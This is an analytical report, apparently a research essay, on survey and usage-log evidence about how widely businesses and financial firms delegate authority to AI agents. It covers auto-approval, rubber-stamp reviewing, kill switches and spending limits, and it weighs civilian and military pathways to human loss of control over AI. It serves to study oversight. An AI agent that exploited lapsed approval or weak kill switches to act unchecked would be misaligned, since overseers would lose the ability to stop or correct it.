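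In the same survey, only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI of any kind, including chatbots, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant. These results fit poorly with the civilian pathway, which requires companies that delegate to AI to gain an advantage over companies that do not. So far, employees' estimates show little of that advantage in earnings. Companies may still delegate because they expect the advantage to come. Their expectations of AI have exceeded its effects before. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

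### The Census Bureau and its change of question

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses, is a better source on ordinary companies. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses from the winter of 2025–26. That many responses nearly eliminates random error, but the results may still be biased because roughly 90% of businesses did not respond, and they may differ from those that did.

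Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used AI only for its advertising could truthfully answer no. In November 2025, the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to figures compiled by the US think tank EIG.

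Little of that jump was growth. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) reports that the old measure had risen by 3.9 percentage points over the previous year. At that pace, two months of growth would account for about 0.7 of the 7.3 points. A single correction factor can't link the two series, because the effect of the wording varied by industry. Allen found that when the question changed, reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

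The old wording also misled people in the other direction. In late November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used it to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had slipped to 11%. That same month, a household survey that Allen cites found that generative AI use at work had risen to 41% of the workforce, the survey's largest quarterly increase.

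Under the new wording, AI use among businesses stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures don't measure the use of agents, because the questionnaire, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), has no separate question about them. It mentions "virtual agents" only as an example of AI, alongside voice recognition, and many businesses would take the phrase to mean a customer-service chatbot.

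The survey question closest to delegation is whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of businesses using AI use it solely to supplement employees' work. Of the businesses that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. These figures are better evidence of how far AI replaces employees' work than of how much authority businesses give it.

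Survey results also depend on the reference period. Statistics Canada found that 19.2% of businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as the US figure. But it asked about use over the previous twelve months in producing goods or delivering services. A firm that tried AI once the previous summer would therefore count as a user in Canada but not in the United States.

### Why large companies report more

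In the period ending 3 May 2026, 32% of US firms with 100 to 249 employees and 37% of those with at least 250 reported using AI. Because large firms employ so many people, weighting firms by employment raises the national rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a rate of 18% without this weighting and 32% with it.

Allen uses this to explain most of the disagreement between US surveys. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which draws far more of its sample from such firms, estimated AI use at 78% in November 2025, weighted by employment, and use of large language models alone at 54%. The 18% and the 78% can both be correct because the 18% is the share of firms that use AI, while the 78% is the share of workers employed at firms that do. Executives may also feel pressure to report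 that their company uses AI.

Large firms report using AI agents more often than small firms partly because they have more departments. If every department in any company has an independent 5% chance of running an agent, a firm with one department has a 5% chance of reporting at least one, while a firm with 20 departments has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). Any question about "at least one" use will therefore make large organisations look more advanced, even if their departments are no more likely to use agents. In June 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics found results consistent with this. Among businesses using AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees described their use as extensive, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more, although large businesses were also less sure how much they used it.

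The arithmetic does not explain why the large organisations in McKinsey's data gained 13 points in a year while the smaller ones stayed at 22%. Large companies probably have more repetitive work, more engineers and more money for integration. But McKinsey counts any organisation with revenue below $1 billion as "smaller", and a company with $800 million in revenue would be among the largest in the Census data. We therefore cannot infer from the flat 22% whether very small businesses, such as corner shops, have started or stopped adopting agents.

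### KPMG's unstable series

Every quarter, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys US business leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The share that had deployed agents was 11% in the first quarter of 2025. It rose to 33% in the second, as HRO Today's *Business Leaders Preparing for Agentic AI Transformation* reports, and to 42% in the third, according to KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025). It then fell to 26% in the fourth quarter, although extending the earlier trend would have put it above 50%.

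KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) attributes the fall partly to leaders adopting stricter ideas of what a true agent is. If so, a company could change its answer from yes to no without turning anything off. Random error is a less likely explanation, because the fall was 16 points and the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points if 130 leaders answered in each quarter.

The sample may have changed as well. KPMG describes the fourth-quarter survey as covering 130 leaders, but the accompanying data tables add up to 305. KPMG also surveyed over 100 leaders in each of three industry groups, including banking, during the same weeks, so the tables may combine those samples. Other answers moved even more abruptly. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q4 2025* (2026), 76% of leaders agreed that companies built around AI were starting to take market share, up from 14% three months earlier.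 Markets do not change that fast, so I expect the questions or the respondents changed instead.

The website State of AI reports that 54% of organisations were "actively deploying agents across core operations" in the first quarter of 2026. That wording differs from "at least some agents", so the series may have another break. KPMG's numbers support the claim that many large US companies have tried agents, but they are much too unstable to show how quickly that number is growing.

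### Central banks and financial regulators in 2026

Central banks have less reason than vendors to want a high number, but their results also vary. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers in its region used AI, about three times the national Census figure (Liberty Street Economics, *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs*, 2026). The survey covered the previous six months and excluded firms that used AI only to search for information. Among firms that used AI, the median share of workers using it was only 17% at service firms and 7% at manufacturers.

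In Germany, 68% of companies told the Bundesbank that they used generative AI or planned to by the end of the year, but only 7% used it on a large scale, according to EconoTimes' *German companies lag in large-scale AI use, BIS publication says* (2026). The 68% figure includes companies that only planned to use generative AI, so a headline citing it can overstate actual use.

Finance has the highest figures for agents specifically. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of 196 UK firms said they were already deploying agents, mostly to recommend actions to people, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). But agents can be widely deployed and still make up a small share of companies' AI applications. Börsianer's *Banken* (2026) reports that the Boston Consulting Group studied 26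 systemically important banks and found that agents made up at most a tenth of AI applications at 88% of them.

Two surveys of Hong Kong's financial industry in 2026 found different rates of agentic AI use. The securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates in July and August, and 30% used agentic AI in their operations, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a research institute surveyed the wider financial sector between January and July and found that 13% of institutions had implemented it. The later date of the regulator's survey may explain some of the gap, but its focus on large groups probably explains more.

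| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, worldwide | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,035 people at smaller organisations | The same | 22% |
| KPMG | Leaders of US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, late 2025 | Agents deployed | 26% |
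| Lewis Silkin | 196 UK financial firms | Deploying agents | 80% |
| Zhou | Hong Kong financial institutions | Agentic AI implemented | 13% |
| Aktagon | 3,500 UK businesses, early 2025 | Uses agentic AI | About 1% |
| Census Bureau | US employer businesses | Any AI in any function in the past two weeks | 17–20% |

### Turning a headline into a range

The calculation below starts from McKinsey's 40% to estimate how many US firms with at least 250 employees have an agent acting in a live process. It combines surveys of different populations, and two of its steps are assumptions.

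1. Convert the 40% into a share of AI users. Nearly nine in ten of all McKinsey's respondents report that their organisation uses AI, so take 90% for the large organisations. The share of users scaling agents is then 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%.
2. Apply this to a population closer to the target. The Census Bureau puts AI use at 37% of firms with at least 250 employees, which gives 0.37 × 0.44, or 16%.
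3. Allow for agents that only search or draft. No survey in the table measures these separately. If only half of the firms scaling agents have one that acts in a live process, the share falls to 8%.
4. Allow for a Census figure that is too low. Some respondents may not know what other departments do. As a generous upper limit, replace 37% with the 78% from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, and assume that every firm scaling agents has at least one that acts. That gives 35%.
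5. Add firms whose agents do real work in what they still call a pilot. If there is one such firm for every four that are scaling, the upper figure rises to 43%.

A defensible range is therefore about 8% to 43%, with the original headline figure near the top. The choice between Census and Atlanta Fed data widens the range slightly more than the assumption about how many agents act. A survey could remove much of the uncertainty by asking companies whether an agent had changed a record, messaged a customer or placed an order in the past two weeks.

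The share is far lower among all US employers. In the British survey, 7% of AI users used agentic AI in 2025. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its US small-business programme in August 2026, and that 18% of the AI users among them used agentic AI. If these shares hold for the 17% to 20% of US businesses that use any AI, between 1% and 4% of US businesses use agents, including agents that do not act. The upper figure may well be too high, because graduates of a business programme are unlikely to be typical owners.

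### The likelihood ratio for agent adoption

Even the low end of these ranges means that thousands of companies use agents in their operations, and that a large share of workers work at companies where agents are at least available. Without such wide civilian exposure to AI agents, the civilian pathway would look considerably weaker.

We would also expect widespread adoption if the arms-race pathway were dominant, since a government that fears a rival has good reason to encourage its industries to use AI. Suppose the probability of adoption at the present level is 0.85 if the civilian pathway is dominant and 0.75 if the arms-race pathway is. The likelihood ratio is then 1.13, about the same as in the earlier example of rising AI use at work. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the ratio would be 1.29, which would raise the probability of the civilian pathway from 50% to only 56%. With 0.8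 for both, it would be exactly 1. Under the first pair of guesses, finding hardly any agents in companies would have had a ratio of 0.6 and lowered the probability of the civilian pathway from 50% to 38%. Low adoption would therefore have been stronger evidence against the civilian pathway than the present level is for it.

Surveys by McKinsey, KPMG and the central banks largely measure the same ratio, and most of them omit whether an agent needs permission before it acts.

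## How to measure the autonomy given to AI in operations and finance

Usage records are better than surveys at showing whether an agent needs permission, because the software logs when someone lets an agent run without asking, even if that person later reports something different. But the records belong to the companies that sell the agents, and each company sees only its own customers and decides what to publish.

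What people say they want can differ from what users do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States about handing everyday and work tasks to agents. In their own words, respondents preferred AI to do much of a task while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision, which is roughly level 3 on the scale of authority. But many heavy users of coding agents switch approval off. Both findings can be true because programmers are not typical of the public, but a forecast based only on stated preferences would have missed this behavior in software.

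### Anthropic's study of agent use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two kinds of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Customers made these calls through Anthropic's API, which lets them build its Claude models into their own software. The API serves thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link separate calls into a complete task. The second kind comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all the work in them is on software.

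Anthropic's researchers used Claude to classify the underlying data because, for privacy reasons, they could not inspect it by hand. Claude estimated whether each API call involved a person and whether anyone could undo the action, and scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

Software engineering made up 49.7% of the calls, back-office work 9.1%, and finance and accounting 4.0%, according to the software company Cosmic's summary of the study. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* claims more in its title than these shares support, because they count calls rather than jobs. A coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times, while a payments agent may need only a few calls to settle an invoice. If the average coding job took 100 calls and the average finance job took 8, the two shares would represent about the same number of jobs.

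About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, a figure Anthropic treats as an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the method, Claude was nearly always right when it marked a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. One cause of these errors was text that a person had written but the agent was only processing, such as a message awaiting moderation. The figure can also leave out human review, because a customer may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

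Even if the 73% figure were accurate, it would not show the AI's authority level, because a person is involved whether they edit a draft (level 1), approve a payment (level 3) or watch an agent they could stop (level 4). The same study's data on approval settings are more informative.

### What auto-approval shows

By default, Claude Code asks before it acts, which puts it at level 3. Users can switch on full auto-approval, and then it carries on until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% among those with around 750 sessions.

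Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. That would be a move from level 3 to level 4. If the user isn't monitoring the agent, it is a move to level 5, even though the setting looks the same.

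The interruption rate is a rough indicator of how actively users monitor the AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) puts a typical session at about four turns. If interruptions were independent across turns, an experienced user would interrupt at least once in 31% of such sessions (1 − 0.91⁴), and a new user in 19%. In the other 69% of experienced users' sessions, the user would not interrupt, but may have watched closely and seen nothing wrong.

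Most interruptions don't look like a person catching a dangerous action. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. These suggest that people were paying attention to the quality of the work, which is useful but differs from checking what the agent is allowed to do.

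The rise from 20% to 40% probably overstates how much individuals change. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. A user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. The comparison is therefore partly between ordinary users and very heavy ones, who may have been keener on automation from the start. Users also have to approve actions by default, so some of the rise comes from people turning off a setting they never wanted. Following the same accounts over time would separate these effects from growing trust.

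The study also found that Claude Code works alone for longer, but only in a very small part of its use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users was doubling.

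The comparison between easy and hard tasks on the API may matter more for the civilian pathway. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex. A person can reasonably approve five steps but not five hundred, so step-by-step approval is hardest to keep for the tasks that save the most labour.

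### The arithmetic of irreversible actions

Only 0.8% of the API calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a million calls would include 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which cannot be unsent, though an apology can often repair the damage. A settled payment to a fraudster would also count as irreversible. The count is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the actions are also sorted by what they did.

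It would also help to know how many of the 8,000 irreversible actions had no human involvement. Anthropic reports the percentages for irreversibility and human involvement separately, so this can't be calculated from them. If irreversible actions had human involvement as often as other calls did, 27% of them, or 2,160, had none. But the number could be close to zero if developers were more careful with actions that nobody can undo, or close to 8,000 if the actions came mainly from automatic mailing systems.

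With nearly a million calls, sampling error is negligible, but classification error still matters. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 actions labelled irreversible would be false entries. Claude could also have missed real cases by labelling irreversible actions as reversible. Researchers should check how often the classifier was right about irreversible actions in particular, because they are so rare that it could be 99% accurate overall and still get most of them wrong.

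Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls appeared to be security evaluations. The published groups exclude any task that only a few customers perform, so they could miss an unusual deployment with a great deal of authority. Because of these limits, the 0.8% figure is poor evidence about the rare cases that matter most for loss of control, though it is decent evidence that routine agent traffic is mostly reversible.

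### Newer records from Anthropic and OpenAI

In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people to find out who made the decisions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each user message led to about ten actions on average.

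A person who sets the goal and leaves the method to someone else is delegating as managers do, and has not obviously lost control. But the study covers only interactive sessions, where a person is present to send messages. It excludes automated runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Level 5 is most likely to occur in those runs. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of its API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on its chat service, Claude.ai. It attributed the difference to customers reaching the API through software.

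Product design also affects how much people delegate. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) scored from 1 to 5 how much people left to Claude's judgement. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork agent. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human message. The gap shrank to 0.26 points when only sessions using Sonnet models were compared.

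Better models therefore cannot explain all of the delegation. A company may give AI more discretion just by moving its staff to a product that normally finishes the job before showing it to them. This is close to the unplanned drift of the civilian pathway. However, a blog post that somebody reads before publication is still a draft, which is level 1.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides records from a second developer, OpenAI, on the use of Codex, its agent for coding and office work. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, 17.3% of people who used Codex or ChatGPT through an organisation's account used Codex, compared with under 1% of those with personal accounts. Finance and accounting was the main type of work for about 1% of Codex users.

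The tasks people give AI agents are growing quickly. In a small sample of personal accounts, the share of Codex users who set at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures count anyone who made one such request in a month, so they do not show how much of the work takes that long. The size of a task also does not determine its authority level, since an agent can spend an hour on an analysis that changes nothing but make a payment in a second.

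OpenAI reports that the number of people outside software who use Codex has grown even faster, rising 189-fold on organisational accounts between August 2025 and June 2026. Multiples this large are easy to reach from a tiny base, and The Next Web points out that every figure comes from the company that sells the product. An independent auditor with access to the logs could check the counts, but would find it harder to tell whether OpenAI chose to publish the most flattering ones.

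Public configuration files are a source of data that no AI developer controls. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) takes descriptions of agents that people have set up on GitHub, the software-sharing site, and matches them to a US government list of occupational tasks. It distinguishes what AI can do, what products make available, what workers use and what they delegate to AI. A configuration is good evidence of delegation because someone took the trouble to write the task down. However, the agent it describes may rarely run, and people who publish their settings on GitHub probably work in software more often than most.

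### Checking whether approval is real

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of approval prompts, and the company now offers a mode in which a model replaces the human approver. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether users review actions carefully. If 93% of the proposed actions are sensible, a careful reviewer would accept 93% of them, but a reviewer who had stopped reading the prompts might accept the same share.

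In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how closely they review an agent's code and actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Careful code review doesn't cover everything an agent does, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

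The "at least one type" threshold is easy to meet, for the same reason as "at least one function" in the adoption surveys. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site. But the same people answered about both code and actions, so careless respondents cannot account for the gap between the two. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and grow tired of prompts.

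A company can directly measure how well human reviewers check an AI's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they refuse. It also recommends a test in which an assessor slips in proposals that contain material errors, with the actions blocked so that approving them has no effect.

The test needs a reasonable number of trials. Suppose a bank plants 20 bad payments and its reviewers catch them all. Reviewers who miss 14% of bad payments would still do this about 5% of the time, so the result can't rule out a miss rate that high. Catching 100 out of 100 would, by the same standard, rule out miss rates above about 3%.

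### Purchasing, customer service, logistics and IT

The general records only partly show which business operations people have delegated. The table below places some of the work in Anthropic's API sample on the authority scale. The levels are inferred from Anthropic's scores for how independently the agent seemed to act, which is related to who has to consent but not the same.

| Work | Anthropic's score for autonomy (1–10) | Likely authority level |
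|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running | 8.0 | 5 for the checks, which change nothing |
| Sending reminders about meetings | 7.6 | 5, with little at stake |
| Alerting staff to urgent business email | 7.5 | 5 for the alert; staff still decide how to respond |
| Triaging customer-service requests | Above 6 | 4 or 5 for the sorting; unknown for refunds |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3 or 4 |

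The highest autonomy scores are for work where mistakes are mostly easy to correct. Installing fixes on a live website was riskier, at 3.6 on the ten-point risk scale, and the agents doing it appeared to act less independently. This pattern is consistent with companies giving AI freedom first where mistakes do little harm. It could be an early stage of the civilian pathway, but for that pathway to continue, companies would later have to extend the freedom to decisions where mistakes do more harm.

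IT operations, which include deploying, configuring and monitoring software, rose from 14% of interactive Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. A mistake in this work can stop a live service, while a mistake in a draft program usually has no effect until someone runs it. Because these sessions were interactive, a person was present to give instructions.

For purchasing, *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) shows where automation would be hardest. It uses a public log of past purchase orders to measure how predictable the next step is at each stage. The next step was hardest to predict mainly where people approved changes or dealt with exceptions. For one group of high-value orders, the uncertainty about the next step after a change to the approval was 3.07 bits, equivalent to choosing among about eight equally likely steps.

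Uncertainty also accumulates over an order. If an agent can safely handle 95% of steps and an order has ten steps, it can complete only about 60% of orders alone (0.95¹⁰), assuming that the difficult steps fall at random. The paper found the same pattern in the log, where the agent could have taken a much larger share of single steps than of whole orders. No agent bought anything in this study, so it is evidence about what a company could delegate. The results suggest using level 5 for routine steps and level 3 for the rest. A company that worked this way would keep some experienced purchasing staff, so it could take the whole job back more easily than one that had closed its purchasing department.

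For customer refunds, the level of autonomy can depend on the amount. Suppose a shop lets an agent refund up to £50 and sends anything larger to a manager. Of 1,000 refunds, 950 average £20 and 50 average £300. The agent then acts alone on 95% of refunds but on only 56% of the money. The shop could accurately cite either figure in a press release. A useful record would give both, along with the limit and how often the shop had raised it.

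In logistics, an instruction can become irreversible as time passes. If an agent sends a lorry of chilled food the wrong way, a dispatcher who recalls it early wastes only diesel, but recalling it after the food has spoiled can't undo the loss. Level 4 is useful here only if the veto period ends while the mistake can still be reversed. Researchers should therefore ask when the dispatcher learns of the instruction, as well as whether the dispatcher is allowed to veto it.

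### Payments

Whether an AI agent's actions can be undone matters most directly when the agent makes payments. Cardholders can often reverse a purchase through a dispute, but money sent to the wrong bank account may be unrecoverable. Companies can restrain a paying agent with a spending limit that caps what it spends, a kill switch that stops it, and rules that determine who bears the loss.

A limit on each payment does not cap the total. An agent that may spend £100 at a time can spend £1 million in 10,000 payments, so the company also needs a limit per day or per supplier. A kill switch stops future payments but does not reverse settled ones. If an agent makes 20 wrong payments of £50 a minute and a person takes half an hour to notice and stop it, the agent will have wrongly paid out £30,000. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring this delay, including how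 long a person takes to gain competent control, and what the agent does during it.

Liability affects how much people delegate. Suppose an agent orders 40 office chairs instead of four, and the seller says the order is valid. If the buyer bears the loss, it has a reason to keep requiring approval for large orders. If the agent's supplier promises to cover mistakes, the buyer has less reason to check and could give the agent more authority even though it is no more reliable. Contract terms and insurance exclusions would therefore be good indicators for the civilian pathway, and they tend to be written before the payments are made.

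### Trading

One group of calls in Anthropic's API sample came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. Claude's ratings of this group averaged 7.7 for autonomy, among the highest in the sample, and only 2.2 for risk. This looks like level 5 in finance, but Anthropic could not determine whether the trades moved real money or were simulated.

Hobbyists probably account for a good part of the trading work in Claude Code, judging by when it happens. Anthropic reports that quantitative trading is among the topics whose share grows most at weekends, alongside gaming and the design of AI agents. Professional trading desks mostly work when the main markets are open. A large number of amateur trading bots would be a matter for consumer protection, but it would offer little evidence about whether banks are giving up control of their capital.

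### Credit and treasury

In lending, a decision affects one applicant at a time and the lender can usually reopen it. When software alone refuses a loan, the decision is level 5 at that point, but EU data-protection law generally entitles the applicant to ask for human review. The number of reviews is a better indicator of autonomy than the right to request one. If 100,000 people are refused and 50 ask for a review, the software has in practice made the final decision in nearly all cases.

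Treasury departments manage a company's own cash by moving money between accounts, placing deposits and hedging against currency movements. They make few decisions, but the sums are large. A treasury agent that made ten transfers a day would barely appear in a sample of a million tool calls, even if it controlled more money than all the customer-service agents in the sample combined. To measure delegation here, a researcher would need to know the largest transfer the agent can make without a second signature, and whether the company has raised that limit since first setting it. A survey of whether "finance" uses agents would count this agent together with one that sorts expense receipts.

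### What financial regulators have found

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) provides a baseline from before agents became common. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority received answers from 118 firms, 75% of which used AI. The firms described 55% of their AI use cases as having some automated decision-making, but only 2% as fully autonomous. They rated 62% of use cases as low materiality, meaning little impact on the firm, and 16% as high.

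The baseline mostly describes older technology. Foundation models made up 17% of use cases, while gradient boosting, an older statistical technique that lenders and insurers use to score risks, made up 32%. So some of the 2% may have been systems that nobody would now call agents.

A use case can also be any size. The median large international bank had 49 use cases, so 2% would be about one per bank. If that one screened card payments for fraud, it could make more decisions in an hour than the other 48 made in a month. The survey does not report how many decisions the autonomous 2% made or how material they were.

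This 2% can't be compared with the 80% from the same regulators' 2026 survey to measure how much autonomy has risen, because the 2% is a share of use cases and the 80% is a share of firms. If every firm had 20 uses of AI and one of them was an agent that recommended actions to staff, all firms would be deploying agents even if no use case was fully autonomous. Most of the agents in the 2026 survey were at level 2.

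The 2024 survey also found that about 46% of firms only partially understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought models from outside. The three most common suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. A bank can switch off a model that it does not fully understand, but recovery may be harder if the bank and its competitors all need replacements from the same few suppliers in the same week.

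Regulators could make the next survey far more useful by asking for the number and value of decisions at each authority level.

### The objection from algorithmic trading

For decades, algorithms have made trades without a person approving each one, and people still control financial markets. One could reasonably conclude that level 5 authority in finance is ordinary automation, and that a rise in it since 2024 does not indicate loss of control.

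Level 5 autonomy is not in itself loss of control, so it is a mistake to treat autonomy alone as the danger. People can still stop or replace trading algorithms, as they could in the Flash Crash. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Exchanges can also halt trading, and a firm can usually survive a few hours without its algorithm.

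Conventional trading algorithms work within narrow limits that people set in advance, and a firm that stops trading for a day loses only some profit. They are comparable to newer agents only as far as the same is true of those agents. An agent that runs a company's purchasing may choose suppliers, negotiate terms and decide what counts as urgent, so it is harder to write down in advance what it must never do. Stopping it may also do more harm, because a company that stops paying its suppliers may have no deliveries by the end of the week.

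Trading also gives the civilian pathway some support. Competition on speed drove firms to remove people from individual trades, and people could not now do that work as fast. The firms kept control by adding limits and ways to stop trading, and by accepting market halts. For a payments or purchasing agent, it is therefore useful to ask whether the company could tolerate the disruption of using its kill switch, which it can't know until it has tried doing so for a full working day.

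Automated trading was well established before 2024, so its existence is equally likely under either pathway and does not help distinguish them. Only a change would be evidence, such as banks letting general-purpose agents set trading strategy without approval.

### Evidence for and against civilian delegation

Heavy users of coding agents have moved away from approving each step, which favours the civilian pathway. This fits the prediction that people stop approving each step when checking is more trouble than the mistakes it prevents, and no rival state was pressing these users to hurry. Humans are also less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones, which supports the same mechanism. Both findings come mainly from one developer's records, so they should share one likelihood ratio.

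It is less clear how well these observations distinguish the two pathways. Programmers would probably tire of approval prompts even if armies posed the greater danger. Suppose the probability of observing this fatigue is 0.8 if the civilian pathway is dominant and 0.6 if the arms-race pathway is. Observing it would then favor the civilian pathway by a likelihood ratio of only 1.33.

The authority that financial firms have given their agents favors the military pathway. If companies were quickly handing consequential decisions to AI, it would probably show in finance, where the work is digital and competitors watch one another closely. Yet UK firms mostly limit agents to making recommendations. This evidence has a probability of 0.6 under the civilian pathway and 0.75 under the military one, a ratio of 0.8. Multiplying this by the first ratio gives about 1.07, which moves the civilian pathway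 from even odds to 52%. If the probability of lapsed approval under the military pathway is 0.75 instead of 0.6, which is also a reasonable estimate, the result falls to 46% and the military pathway becomes more likely.

It would be much stronger evidence if companies dropped approval for large purchases while armed forces kept it for comparable decisions. This observation had a ratio of 3 in the earlier example. The studies by Anthropic and OpenAI do not show this change, but they probably would not reveal it even if it had happened, because they do not report the size of purchases or who signs for them. The indicator should therefore stay at "unknown" and not count against the civilian pathway.

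In these records, the AI developers themselves delegate most deeply to AI. Johnston and colleagues found that by June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the text and code that OpenAI's staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT, measured in tokens, the units that models read and write. About 29% of the staff who used Codex had run five or more agents at once during the week. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions in an internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

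OpenAI's employees have unlimited use of the product, training in how to use it and colleagues who built it, so ordinary companies may never adopt it as quickly. The figures also measure volume and interruptions, not whether staff could still do the work themselves. But we would be more likely to see these figures if loss of control would begin inside an AI developer than if it would begin with a bank or an army. If we consider four possible answers instead of two, this part of the usage record makes both main pathways, civilian and military, somewhat less likely.

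## How to read defence contracts with frontier AI developers

Armed forces publish far less about their use of AI than Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their customers, so contracts are often the best place to start when studying military use. But contracts are easy to misread. In a headline such as "Pentagon awards $200 million for AI", the figure is the most the government may spend. The headline doesn't show whether the government has spent anything, which networks the software runs on, or whether anybody outside the military can object to a use.

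### Six questions to ask of a contract

1. What is the ceiling? The contract ceiling works like the limit on a credit card, and a high limit is not a purchase.
2. How much money has the government committed? A ministry that signs a contract with a $200 million ceiling and orders a $2 million pilot has committed 1% of the headline figure.
3. How long does the contract run? A two-year ceiling has to be halved before anyone compares it with a company's annual revenue.
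4. Which network does the AI run on? On an unclassified network, staff mostly do office work. On a classified one, the same model can reach intelligence reports and operational plans, and outsiders will learn much less about how people use it.
5. Which uses does the contract permit? A list of uses is narrower than "all lawful uses", which covers anything the law does not forbid and grows whenever the law loosens.
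6. Who can monitor or refuse a use? A supplier may be able to see what the customer does with the model, object under its terms of service, or train the model to decline. It can lose some of these powers once the model runs on the government's own computers.

The last three questions matter more for loss of control than the first three. But a permission, too, sets only an upper limit on use. A contract that permits an army to use a model for targeting leaves open whether the model drafts, recommends or acts.

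### The four awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for a total of $800 million. The announcement gives no committed sum, so the answer to the second question is "unknown". The awards run for two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*, so the ceiling averages $100 million a year for each company.

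The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows" for warfighting, intelligence and ordinary administration. CDAO described its approach as "commercial-first", meaning it would rather adapt products that companies already sell than commission its own. Its head, Doug Matty, said AI was transforming the department's ability to keep its advantage over adversaries. This gives some support to both pathways, since the products come from the civilian market and rivalry is part of the reason for buying them.

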